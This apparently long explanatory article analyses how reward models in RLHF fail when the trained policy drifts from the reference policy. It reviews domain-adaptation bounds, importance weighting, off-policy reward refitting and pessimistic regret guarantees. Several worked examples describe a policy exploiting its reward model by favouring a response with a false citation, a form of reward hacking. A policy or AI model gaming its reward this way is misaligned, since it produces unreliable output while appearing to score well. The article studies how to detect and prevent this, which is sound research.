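In the example with the false source, the best multiple for absolute error is 0.6 under both distributions, so the second and fourth terms are zero for that candidate. The discrepancy is 0.042 and the first term is 0.24, for a total of 0.28 against a true error of 0.24. The bound still holds despite the misspecification, but developers without labels from P can compute only the discrepancy, which is a small part of the total.

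Mansour and colleagues estimate the discrepancy by sampling unlabelled responses from both policies and finding the pair of candidate reward models whose disagreement changes most between the samples. They bound the sampling error by the Rademacher complexity of the class plus a confidence term. For the one-feature class and absolute error, this bound is 0.24 with 10,000 responses from each policy, several times the discrepancy, and 0.024 with a million from each.

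Developers can also choose weights for the labelled responses that minimise the discrepancy. Mansour and colleagues reduce this to a convex optimisation problem for squared loss and linear functions. Suppose a sample misses response 4. Giving 86% of the weight to response 1 and 14% to response 3 makes the average of φ² equal to 1.06, as under P, so the discrepancy is zero. If the class can score response 4 separately, reweighting the other responses cannot help, because response 4 has 40% of the probability under P. Cortes, Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) later gave up fixed weights for the training points in *Adaptation Algorithm and Theory Based on Generalized Discrepancy*, and obtained better bounds and experimental results than discrepancy minimisation.

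### Training a classifier to measure the shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study binary classification. A reward model fits this setting if the input is a pair of responses and the prediction is which one is better. Their divergence between P and Q is

d = 2 · max over h, h′ of |Pr_P(h ≠ h′) − Pr_Q(h ≠ h′)|,

and their bound, with unlimited unlabelled data, is

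error under P ≤ error under Q + d/2 + λ.

Here λ is the lowest sum of the two errors that any single candidate achieves, and the candidate that achieves it is the best joint hypothesis. If λ is large, no candidate predicts well on both distributions, and a low training error is weak evidence of a low error under the new policy.

Suppose the class contains two reward models that order the first three responses identically, but one ranks response 4 first and the other ranks it last. They disagree on 2% of pairs under Q and 48% under P, so d/2 is 0.46. If the second model is right, λ is zero and the bound on the first model's error under P is 0.02 + 0.46 = 0.48, which equals its true error.

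Suppose instead that both candidates put response 4 first and differ only in how they order responses 2 and 3. They disagree on 3.6% of pairs under Q and 12% under P, so d/2 falls to 0.08. But if response 4 is actually the worst, λ is at least 0.50. In that case, shrinking the class has moved the risk from the divergence, which developers can estimate without labels, to λ, which they can't estimate without them.

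For a fixed reward class, developers can estimate the divergence by training a classifier to separate pairs from the reference policy, labelled 0, from pairs from the new policy, labelled 1. If the classifier's two error rates add up to e, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − e). The classifier must predict 1 where two candidate reward models disagree (or where they agree). An unrestricted classifier would also use harmless stylistic differences, such as the greeting, and the estimate would be close to its maximum of 2.

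Finding the best classifier of the required form is usually intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues trained an ordinary linear classifier in their experiments. This gives a lower bound on the divergence, but the theorem needs an upper bound. The theorem also adds a large sampling term. The class of classifiers in those experiments has a VC dimension (a measure of the complexity of a set of classifiers) of 1,601. For that class, the term is 0.86 with a million unlabelled examples from each distribution and falls to 0.1 only at about 100 million.

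The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product, then tested it on reviews of another. The estimated divergence correlated well with the loss from changing products, although there was far too little data for a meaningful numerical bound. They ignored λ because people praise books and kitchenware in much the same words. They acknowledged that estimating λ requires labels from the target distribution, and that with enough of those labels they would not need to adapt a classifier.

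They also analysed training on a mixture of old and new labels. With a VC dimension of 1,601 and a total divergence of 0.715, including λ, discarding the old data altogether minimises their bound once there are about 3,130 new labels. By then, the old data would add more bias than they remove in random error. This threshold comes from minimising an upper bound, so it is only a rough guide to when old preference data stop being useful.

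Neither the bound of Mansour and colleagues nor that of Ben-David and colleagues is always tighter. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the Mansour bound can be tighter in plausible cases, partly because fewer of its terms involve the true labelling rule. Both bounds have at least one term that depends on labels under P.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A better learning method could not remove that term. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider any method that receives labelled inputs from Q and unlabelled inputs from P. They examine three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence, and a small λ.

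Their first theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. For classes that meet a mild condition, there are distributions P and Q such that, for any method and sample sizes, some labelling rule satisfies both assumptions but, with probability at least one half, makes the method wrong on at least half of P. Their second theorem gives the same conclusion for covariate shift and a small divergence, if the class is simple compared with the number of possible inputs.

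The construction behind the second theorem places inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. Q uses the odd-numbered points and P the even-numbered ones. The candidates are thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right, so two of them disagree on an interval. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of P and Q, so the divergence is tiny. All the labels under Q are 0. The labels under P might be all 0 or all 1, and both are consistent with covariate shift because no input occurs under both distributions. The training data are identical in the two cases, and a method's error rates under P in the two cases add up to 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

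For a reward model, the two cases are two possible true rewards that agree on everything the reference policy writes but rank the new policy's responses in opposite ways. Importance weights do not help, because the new responses have infinite weights. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the problem remains if the missing points have tiny probabilities, as they would under a language model.

The theorems do not apply to the earlier importance-weighted bounds because those bounds assume weights small enough for the sample size. Without that assumption, developers need both a small divergence and a small λ. These two conditions suffice even if the covariate-shift assumption does not hold, so the paper calls covariate shift "in a sense irrelevant in this setting".

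In two further examples, the new distribution P covers only a small part of the old distribution Q. Training on reweighted data reduces the error under P from 1 to 0 if the labels in that part stay the same, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they have flipped. The second example violates covariate shift, as new labelling guidelines might. The labelled sample from Q and the unlabelled sample from P look the same in both examples, so we cannot tell from them whether reweighting will help.

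### Feature coverage and stability

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study how a trained policy performs on new prompts, assuming that the true reward is linear in known features φ and available during training. The policy maximises average reward minus a KL penalty on n prompts, and has the form π₀ · exp(θᵀφ), rescaled to sum to 1. They prove bounds on how far its penalised reward over all prompts falls below the optimum.

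Let V be the covariance matrix of the features of the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. In the favourable case, the same average taken over all prompts has eigenvalues of at least some positive σ for every θ. Training on enough prompts then recovers the true parameters exactly, with high probability. For 10 features, feature vectors and true parameters of length at most 1, a failure probability of 0.05 and the largest possible σ, 0.1, the theorem requires about 1.5 million prompts.

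Their main result replaces this condition with feature coverage, which requires the part of any feature vector outside the column space of V to have length at most of order 1/n. This column space is the set of directions in which the features vary on the training prompts. Feature coverage must hold for every prompt and response, including rare ones. If one prompt in a million involves a new direction, a training set of 10,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and feature coverage will fail unless the component in that direction is tiny.

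The proof uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result of training changes when one training prompt is replaced. If the policy's penalised reward on every prompt changes by at most a small amount, its average on the training prompts must be close to its average on all prompts. Under feature coverage, the change is at most

Γ/n + 2RC · √(Γ/n),

where R limits the length of the fitted parameters, C limits the length of the feature vectors, and Γ is a constant that depends on the eigenvalues of V. The shortfall from the optimum therefore shrinks like n^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic factors.

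If the features vary in k directions, Γ grows at least in proportion to k, although Li and colleagues describe the rate as independent of dimension. This is because Γ contains the largest eigenvalue of V divided by a product of two smallest positive eigenvalues, and the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most C²/k. A direction that appears only in very improbable responses counts as covered, but its tiny eigenvalue makes Γ huge. Rare responses therefore still weaken the bound, through Γ instead of a density ratio.

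Practical training only approximates the optimum on the n training prompts. After T steps, the shortfall is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) for gradient ascent and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) for stochastic gradient ascent. Matching the n^(−1/2) rate for exact optimisation takes about n² steps of gradient ascent or n⁴ steps of stochastic gradient ascent. For 10,000 prompts, that is 10⁸ or 10¹⁶ steps. Simulations with 24 and 32 features agreed with the n^(−1/2) rate.

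The theory takes the true reward as given, so it gives no information about the error of a reward model fitted to preferences. In the one-feature example, a single prompt is enough to meet the coverage condition because the feature already varies in its only direction. But if the true reward is not linear, a multiple of the feature can be badly wrong on response 4. Li and colleagues warn that applying their guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could lead developers to underestimate alignment errors.

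## Refitting the reward model with importance weights

Developers can also use importance weights to train a new reward model. They multiply the loss on each labelled pair by its density ratio and minimise the total, so pairs that the new policy is likely to produce count for more. Whether this helps depends mainly on whether the reward class contains the true reward.

### When weighting changes the best fit

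In the earlier example of a misspecified class, every candidate reward model is a multiple of one feature, but response 4 cites a nonexistent source and has a true reward of zero. With unlimited data and squared error, the two ways of fitting give these results.

| Fit | Multiple chosen | Root mean squared error under Q | Root mean squared error under P | Average overestimate under P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
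| Unweighted | 0.594 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Weighted | 0.374 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.009 |

Weighting almost removes the average overestimate, but only because the model now underrates the first three responses by about as much as it overrates the fourth. The ranking does not change. The weighted fit still scores response 4 above response 2 (0.37 against 0.30), although their true rewards are 0 and 0.48. Training a policy on the new scores would still favour the false citation, because no reward model in this class can represent what is wrong with it.

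The weighted fit also varies a lot between small samples. With 100 responses, it typically gives 0.60 if the sample contains no copies of response 4, 0.37 if it contains one and 0.27 if it contains two.

### When plain maximum likelihood is enough

If the class contains the true reward, the same candidate is best under both distributions, and weighting only adds variance. Suppose the true reward in the example were a multiple of the feature and the labels were noisy scores. With a large sample, the weighted fit would need about 15 times as much data as the unweighted fit to reach the same accuracy under P, because most of its information would come from the rare copies of response 4.

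Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a general result of this kind. For a class with d parameters that meets certain regularity conditions, and a large enough n, unweighted maximum likelihood has an excess loss under P of at most

c · Tr(I_P I_Q⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n,

where c is a constant and I_P and I_Q are the Fisher information matrices under the two distributions. The inverse of I_Q describes how uncertain the data leave the parameters, and I_P describes how much an error in each parameter costs under the new policy. The density ratio does not appear and need not be bounded. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for every possible method, so no cleverer use of the same labels can do better by more than a constant and logarithmic factor.

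For linear regression, the trace adds up the ratios of squared error under P to squared error under Q over all independent directions, while the coefficient C(R) takes only the largest. In the earlier case of standard normal features whose mean shifts by √18, the trace for ten features is 28, compared with 10 without the shift, so unweighted fitting needs about 2.8 times as much data. By the standard large-sample formula, weighted fitting needs about 30 million times as much data as unweighted fitting under the same shift, because d2 is 66 million.

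Their logistic regression example is closer to preference learning, since a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards is a logistic regression on feature differences. The inputs lie on a sphere under Q and on a shifted copy of it under P. The two spheres barely intersect, so importance weights are useless, but maximum likelihood still works because the coefficients it learns on one sphere also determine the predictions on the other. But the guarantee requires a sample size of at least order d⁴(1 + r⁶), where d is the number of features and r is the size of the shift. For ten features and a shift of √18, this is about 58 million, ignoring constants. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not be tight.

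Ge and colleagues show that when the class is misspecified, unweighted fitting can converge to the wrong answer where weighted fitting converges to the right one. Their bound for weighted fitting also shrinks like 1/n, but it requires the density ratio to be bounded. They show that weighting is optimal only for specially constructed distributions and classes.

Which case applies to a neural reward model is debatable. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified. But their theorem requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which a network with more parameters than labelled pairs does not have. They also cite work by Ma and others showing that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for the very flexible classes used in kernel methods, even when the class contains the truth. A larger network may therefore reduce misspecification without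 making the theorem apply.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues assume that the class of reward models does not contain the labellers' true reward. The model that best predicts preferences between the reference policy's responses then differs, in general, from the one that is best for the current policy. More preference data from the reference policy would bring the fitted model closer to the first model, so even unlimited data might not lead to the best policy.

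Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model during training without collecting new labels. It works as follows.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, label them and fit a reward model in the usual way.
2. Train the policy against this reward model with PPO for k samples, with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy.
3. Calculate the probability of every stored response under the new policy and under the original reference policy, and turn these into a weight for each pair.
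4. Refit the reward model to the same labels with these weights.
5. Continue training the policy against the refitted model, with the KL penalty now measured from the policy at the end of the last round.
6. Repeat the last three steps for the chosen number of rounds.

Ideally the reward model would be refitted after every policy update, but that would take too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues used rounds of k = 100,000 in their main experiments and got worse final results with shorter rounds. They suspect the cause is PPO's value function, which predicts the reward a policy will earn. They reset it whenever the reward model changes, so its predictions are poor at the start of each round.

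The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues move its reference point because they expect the refitted model to be most accurate near the latest policy. If the weights barely change the fit, this reason no longer holds, and the change is only a reference reset that lets the policy move further from the labelled data.

### What the theorem covers

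Theorem 1 of Ackermann and colleagues assumes that no weight exceeds W and no loss exceeds C. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted fit's preference loss under the new policy exceeds that of the best reward model in the class by at most

4W · ℜ_n(F) + W · C · √(2 log(2/δ) / n).

Here F is the set of reward differences that the class can produce, and ℜ_n(F) is its Rademacher complexity. The proof adapts the standard argument for an unweighted loss. Multiplying the loss by a weight of up to W makes its range and its sensitivity to the reward difference up to W times as large, so every term gains a factor of W.

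This factor makes the bound very loose. In the four-response example, the largest weight for a pair is 1,600. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is 1.31, and for the 278,496 pairs in the experiments below, the second term alone is 10.8 at δ = 0.05, although the true excess cannot be more than 1. To bring that term down to 0.1, W would have to be below 15, so no response could become more than about 3.8 times as likely. A bound based on d2 would be tighter, since √d2 for pairs is only 17 here, but the Rademacher term would remain.

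The theorem also does not cover the algorithm as run. Its proof assumes that the target policy is fixed and that the labelled pairs are independent draws from Q. But from the second round onwards, the policy has been trained against a reward model fitted to those same pairs, so the weights depend on the labels. This could do real harm with human labels, since a poor response can win a comparison by chance. The first reward model would then overrate that response, the policy would make it more likely, and the pair would get a larger weight in the next fit, so the refitted model would rely even more on the mistaken label.

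Splitting the data would repair the proof. With three rounds, the developers could use a different third of the 278,496 pairs for each fit, which would make the second term √3 times as large. A union bound over policies and reward models would let them use all the pairs for every fit.

Even for a fixed policy, the theorem compares the refitted model only with the best model in its class. In the example with the false citation, the weighted fit would match that best model given unlimited data and still have a root mean squared error of 0.30.

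### The experiments

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, a bumpy reward function and a reward model with only four hidden units. They used the exact weights. Under ordinary PPO, the true reward rose and then fell as the reward model became inaccurate for the policy's actions. With refitting, the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds. These conditions are ideal for weighting because the reward model is far too simple for its task and the policies can differ in only two dimensions.

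The language-model experiments used a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters in place of human labellers. The supervised fine-tuned model generated 278,496 pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the winner. The main task was to summarise Reddit posts, and the second was to answer short chatbot requests. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained with GRPO, a method related to PPO that compares several responses to each prompt. The next table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

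| Task and model | PPO or GRPO | DPO | Weighted DPO | Refitting, two rounds | Refitting, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
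| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The first row averages three seeds, each with its own supervised fine-tuned model and preference data. The standard deviations were 2.7 points for PPO, 2.9 for two rounds of refitting and 1.7 for three, so the improvement in that row is unlikely to be due to chance. The other rows come from single runs, but most of the gains on summaries are large enough to be convincing. The chatbot gains of two to four points are not. PPO ran for 300,000 samples, as many as the three-round runs and more than the two-round runs, so extra policy training does not explain the difference.

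The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. With this setup, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons, two rounds of refitting won 62.9%, and three rounds won 70.4%. In a longer run with the gold model, the win rate was 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five. Three rounds took 653 minutes in total, compared with 549 for PPO.

### What produced the improvement

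The full method differs from PPO in several ways, and Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. They ran these tests on summarisation with Pythia 1B, using one seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

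Moving the KL reference, without changing the reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and three rounds of the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than the variation between seeds in the main experiment. A weaker KL penalty would be a simpler explanation for part of the gain. Adjusting β improved ordinary PPO, but PPO's best gold score was still below the full method's.

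The table doesn't include a run in which the reward model is refitted to the same data without weights. Such a refit could help by itself, because two networks trained on the same labels often make different mistakes, and a policy that has learned to exploit the first network's mistakes may not be able to exploit the second's. Without this comparison, one can't tell how much of the 4.2 points comes from importance weighting.

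The weights probably contributed little. In the main experiments, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by raising them to the power η = 0.001, which turns a weight of e¹⁰⁰ into about 1.1. They also used relative weights, which capped the ratio at 10 before flattening and so limited the final weight to about 1.002. A pair that the new policy made e¹⁰⁰ times less likely would still have a weight of about 0.9.

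As before, we can read flattened weights as exact weights for a policy between the reference policy and the new one. The next table shows how close that policy is to the reference policy under the log-normal model when the new policy's KL divergence is 9. The win rates come from separate two-round runs with a variant of Pythia 1B, without the cap from relative weights.

| η | Flattened value of a weight of e¹⁰⁰ | KL divergence of the intermediate policy | Win rate |
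|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20 | 0.008 | 72.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.0009 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 1.3 | 0.00008 | 70.0% |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.000009 | 74.3% |

All four settings of η beat PPO, which scored 64.4% in the same comparison, but the win rate shows no trend as η changes by a factor of 30. This is what one would expect if the weights hardly mattered and the differences were noise. Even at η = 0.03, the refit targets a policy almost identical to the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that η = 0.001 approximates the geometric mean of the token ratios for their chatbot responses, which have 106 tokens each. But the weights apply to pairs of responses, and the geometric mean over a pair's 212 tokens corresponds to η of about 0.005, so their weights are flatter than the geometric mean would make them.

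The theorem and the language-model experiments therefore support different claims. The theorem applies to exact weights, which would be too large to use for long responses. The experiments show that a training recipe with nearly equal weights beats standard PPO, probably largely because of the moved KL reference.

### Weighted preference optimisation

The "weighted DPO" in the results table is weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which Zhou and others proposed in 2024. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that these probabilities are only the numerator of the density ratio. Without the denominator, the weights correct for the shift only if the reference policy gives every response the same probability.

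In the four-response example, the WPO weights for single responses are 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. After weighting, response 1 has 50% of the influence on the fit and response 4 has 3%, although the new policy produces them 10% and 40% of the time. So WPO favours responses that both policies produce often. This keeps the variance low but gives little weight to the rare responses that optimisation may exploit.

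In their experiments, Ackermann and colleagues used a version of WPO that adjusts the weights for response length. They say it consistently improves on DPO, but in their table it beats DPO on three of the six combinations of task and model and loses on the other three.

### Weights in large neural networks

Even exact weights may have little effect on a network that can fit all its training labels. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights changed the classifiers' predictions early in training, but the effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Classifiers with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as classifiers that differed only in random seed (78%). The effect also faded when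 they fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, to recognise paraphrases.

The explanation comes from simpler linear models. If some setting of the parameters classifies every training example correctly, scaling up the parameters always reduces the logistic loss further, so training never reaches a minimum. The parameters keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin between the classes. This separator depends only on the positions of the examples, so the importance weights don't affect it. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, as did batch normalisation. But the strength of the weighting then depends on a regularisation setting that is unrelated to the density ratio.

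Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the linear result for weights between 1/M and M. After t steps of gradient descent, the distance from the widest-margin direction is at most of order

(log n + KL(p*‖w) + M) / (γ log t),

where γ is the widest margin, w now stands for the weights scaled to sum to 1, and p* measures how much each example contributes to the widest-margin separator. The weights affect only the numerator, so their influence disappears in the limit. But log t grows very slowly. Halving the bound after 10,000 steps would take 100 million steps, and a reward model may stop training long before the weights become irrelevant.

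The size of the weights also matters. The logistic loss resembles an exponential loss on confidently correct pairs, and multiplying an exponential loss by w is the same as subtracting log w from the reward difference. A weight of 256 is equivalent to a shift of 5.5, and a weight of e¹⁰⁰ to a shift of 100. Exact weights for long responses could therefore influence a reward model throughout any realistic training run. The flattened weights in Ackermann and colleagues' main experiments are equivalent to shifts of about 0.1 at most, which training could quickly overwhelm.

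If no reward model in the class can fit every label, the weights have a lasting effect. Xu and colleagues show that, for linear models, the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that cannot be separated. Human preference data contain contradictory labels, but a large network may still memorise them when every pair of responses is different. Labels that always favour the response a gold model scores higher contain no such contradictions, so they are easier to separate.

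*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication with toy data and images, also finds that weights matter mainly early in training. It finds that L2 regularisation restores some of their effect only when the training classes are balanced. All these image and toy experiments are only indirect evidence about RLHF, because they weight examples by class, whereas a reward model would need a different weight for each pair.

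### Fresh labels

The most direct alternative is to label pairs of responses from the new policy. Ackermann and colleagues reject this option as slow and expensive and do not test it. A test with a gold model as labeller would have required only computing time.

The effective sample size roughly estimates how many new labels would match the old ones. In the four-response example, d2 for pairs is 296, so 278,496 old pairs carry about as much information as 940 new ones. If log w is normal, d2 is 55 at a KL divergence of 1, and the old pairs match about 5,100 new ones. At a KL divergence of 9, they carry less information than a single new pair. The further the policy moves, the fewer new labels are needed to outperform importance weighting.

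New labels also avoid assuming that labellers would judge the new responses by the old rule, and they can show that an exploited response is bad even if it never appeared in the original data. But they go out of date as the policy keeps changing. Wolf and colleagues refitted the reward model to new comparisons between rounds but did not compare this with reweighting.

Automatic labels cost less than human labels but are less reliable. One method that uses them, Reward Learning on Policy, has the policy answer each prompt several times. A separate model groups answers with the same meaning, and the method labels an answer from the largest group as better than one from outside it. Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented this method and found that it did worse than PPO on summaries (57.1% against 62.9% for Pythia 1B, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points). An answer that the policy gives often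 may not be good, particularly if the policy has already learned to exploit its reward model.

### Updating the reward model from the policy's internal states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step without new human labels or density ratios. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numerical representations the policy computes as it processes a response. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text. Training changes only this layer and the final scoring layer, which keeps the computation low enough for frequent updates.

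The labels for these updates come from the reward model itself. For each prompt, R2M treats the highest-scoring response as the winner of a comparison and the lowest-scoring response as the loser. A second term in the loss encourages larger differences between the scores for the same prompt. In the four-response example, the reward model gives its highest score to response 4, the one it overrates most, so the update would reinforce the error. The hidden states may contain useful information about quality, but R2M uses no outside judgement to correct a confident mistake.

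The reported results are nevertheless good. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, R2M raised the win rate from 75.3% to 81.6% when added to RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each response's score with the average for the other responses to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, it raised the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 30.2% to 38.2%. The hidden states seem to matter, because the Llama model's win rate fell to 26.4% when Huang, Xia and colleagues replaced them with random noise, and was 31.8% when they updated only the scoring layer, without hidden states.

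These win rates cannot be compared directly with those of Ackermann and colleagues. For the same size of Pythia model, the starting policy won 42.3% of comparisons in one paper and 28.1% in the other.

R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, from 72.3% to between 77% and 79%. But those pairs did not come from the trained policy, so the test does not measure accuracy on the responses the reward model was scoring. The higher rewards during training are even weaker evidence, because R2M's loss favours more spread-out scores. Testing whether R2M reduces the error under P would require independent labels on the final policy's responses.

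## From reward error to the policy's true reward

A bound on reward error limits how wrong the reward model is about a policy, but it does not directly bound the policy's regret, which measures how good the policy is compared with others the developers could have trained. If J(π) is a policy's average true reward, the regret of the trained policy π̂ against a comparison policy π* is J(π*) − J(π̂).

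### The regret inequality

Let Ĵ(π) be the policy's average learned score. Adding and subtracting the scores of both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If π̂ has the highest average score of any policy in a class that includes π*, the middle bracket is at most zero. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The regret is at most the amount by which the reward model underrates π* plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change this bound. If the developers train with a KL penalty, the bound gains a term β · KL(π*‖π₀), because the penalty may keep π̂ closer to π₀ than π* is.

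In the four-response example, the scores are 0.02, 0.36, 0.57 and 1, so the true rewards are 0, 0.31, 0.47 and 0.40. Without a penalty, the trained policy always gives response 4, while the best policy always gives response 3. The bound is −0.10 + 0.60 = 0.50, but the regret is 0.07. The bound is larger because the inequality discards the middle bracket, which is −0.43. The bound is close to the regret only when the reward model scores the two policies about equally.

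### Which policies the data must cover

Let s be the reward model's root mean squared error under Q. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to each term gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ s · [√d2(π*) + √d2(π̂)].

Whoever states the guarantee can keep the second moment d2(π*) small by choosing a π* that the preference data cover well. But d2(π̂) is unknown before training, because π̂ is found by searching for high scores. A guarantee made in advance therefore has to use the largest d2 in the policy class, which means it depends on all-policy coverage. If the class contains every policy, the largest d2 for a single prompt is one divided by the probability of the rarest response, which is 100 in the example and extremely large for text.

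Single-policy coverage requires only that d2(π*) is moderate. A guarantee of this kind also applies when π* is the reference policy, whose d2 is 1, so training will not leave the policy much worse than before. Huang, Zhan and colleagues describe single-policy coverage as the gold standard for learning from a fixed dataset. They note that methods that simply optimise the learned reward, including DPO, generally need all-policy coverage.

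### How pessimism removes the second requirement

By Cauchy–Schwarz, every policy's true reward is at least Ĵ(π) − s√d2(π). Suppose the developers maximise this lower limit instead of the score. Then

J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − s√d2(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π*) − s√d2(π*) ≥ J(π*) − 2s√d2(π*).

The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest lower bound. The regret is at most 2s√d2(π*). This does not depend on d2(π̂) because training already penalised π̂ for poor coverage.

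The next table applies this to the four-response example, where s is 0.0727.

| Policy | Average learned score | Allowance, s√d2 | Lower limit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.147 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.108 |
| KL-penalised policy | 0.645 | 0.302 | 0.343 | 0.363 |
| Always response 4 | 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.273 | 0.400 |
| Always response 3 | 0.570 | 0.242 | 0.328 | 0.470 |
| Highest lower limit | 0.701 | 0.278 | 0.423 | 0.449 |

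The pessimistic policy gives response 3 about 70% of the time and response 4 about 30%. Its regret against the best policy is 0.02, well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.48. Pessimism makes the policy split its probability between a response with a high score but little evidence and one with a lower score but more evidence, without identifying response 3 as the best. The method depends on s, so if the developers underestimate the error under Q, the lower limit may be too high and the guarantee fails.

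### Guarantees from preference data

With preference data, developers don't know s, but they can use the set of reward models that the labels leave plausible. They choose the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline policy across this set. They use improvement because labels reveal only differences in reward. If the set contains the true reward, then by the same reasoning as above, the regret is at most the largest amount by which a plausible reward model underestimates the improvement of π*. Suppose every reward model in the set has a mean squared error of at most 0.0084 on reward differences, the figure derived earlier for 100,000 pairs and a million candidates. The regret against any π* with a d2 of 17.2 is then at most 0.26, however far the trained policy has moved.

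In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove such a guarantee for rewards that are linear in d known features, with bounded features and parameters. Their plausible set is an ellipsoid around the maximum likelihood estimate. When the matrix Σ below is invertible, the regret is at most a constant times

(1/κ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · ‖Σ^(−1/2) (E_π*[φ] − v)‖.

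Here κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function, as before, and Σ is the average over the dataset of xxᵀ, where x is the difference in features between the two responses. The last factor measures how well the data cover the features of π*. The vector v can be any fixed vector, and a common feature vector in the data is a sensible choice. Without v, the bound would treat a feature shared by all responses as uncovered because it never varies within a pair, even though it has no effect on which response is better.

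Zhu, Jordan and Jiao also construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximises the reward fitted by maximum likelihood has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like 1/√n. They then prove that, in the worst case, no method can achieve regret of lower order than √(d/n) times the coverage factor. This lower bound does not contain 1/κ, so it does not show that regret must grow exponentially with the reward range.

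Zhan, Uehara and colleagues extend the guarantee to general reward classes in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their plausible set contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of the best. If the class contains the true reward and all rewards are bounded, the regret is at most a constant times

(C/κ) · √(log(N/δ) / n),

where N is the bracketing number of the class and C is the preference-based coverage coefficient for π*. If the baseline is the policy that wrote the data, C is zero when π* is that same policy. The trained policy is then, with high probability, at least as good as the one that wrote the data. The drawback is computational, because finding the policy with the best worst case is hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the set with a penalty on the likelihood, which is easier to optimise.

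They also ask whether coverage could be measured one step at a time, which for text would mean one token at a time. This would help because the ratios of single tokens multiply over a response, so the ratio for the whole response can be far larger. But their Theorem 2 rules this out when people judge whole sequences. For any limit above 1 on the per-step ratio, there are problems in which every method's expected regret stays above a positive constant, however many comparisons it has, even if the reward is a sum of rewards for individual steps. Another lower bound shows that the guarantee has to depend on the ratio for the whole sequence.

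### An imitation loss as pessimism

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) look for a version that developers can run on a language model. In their theoretical method, the policy competes against a reward model that minimises a weighted sum of its preference loss and the policy's advantage over a baseline. The reward model therefore gives the policy low scores wherever that is consistent with the preference labels.

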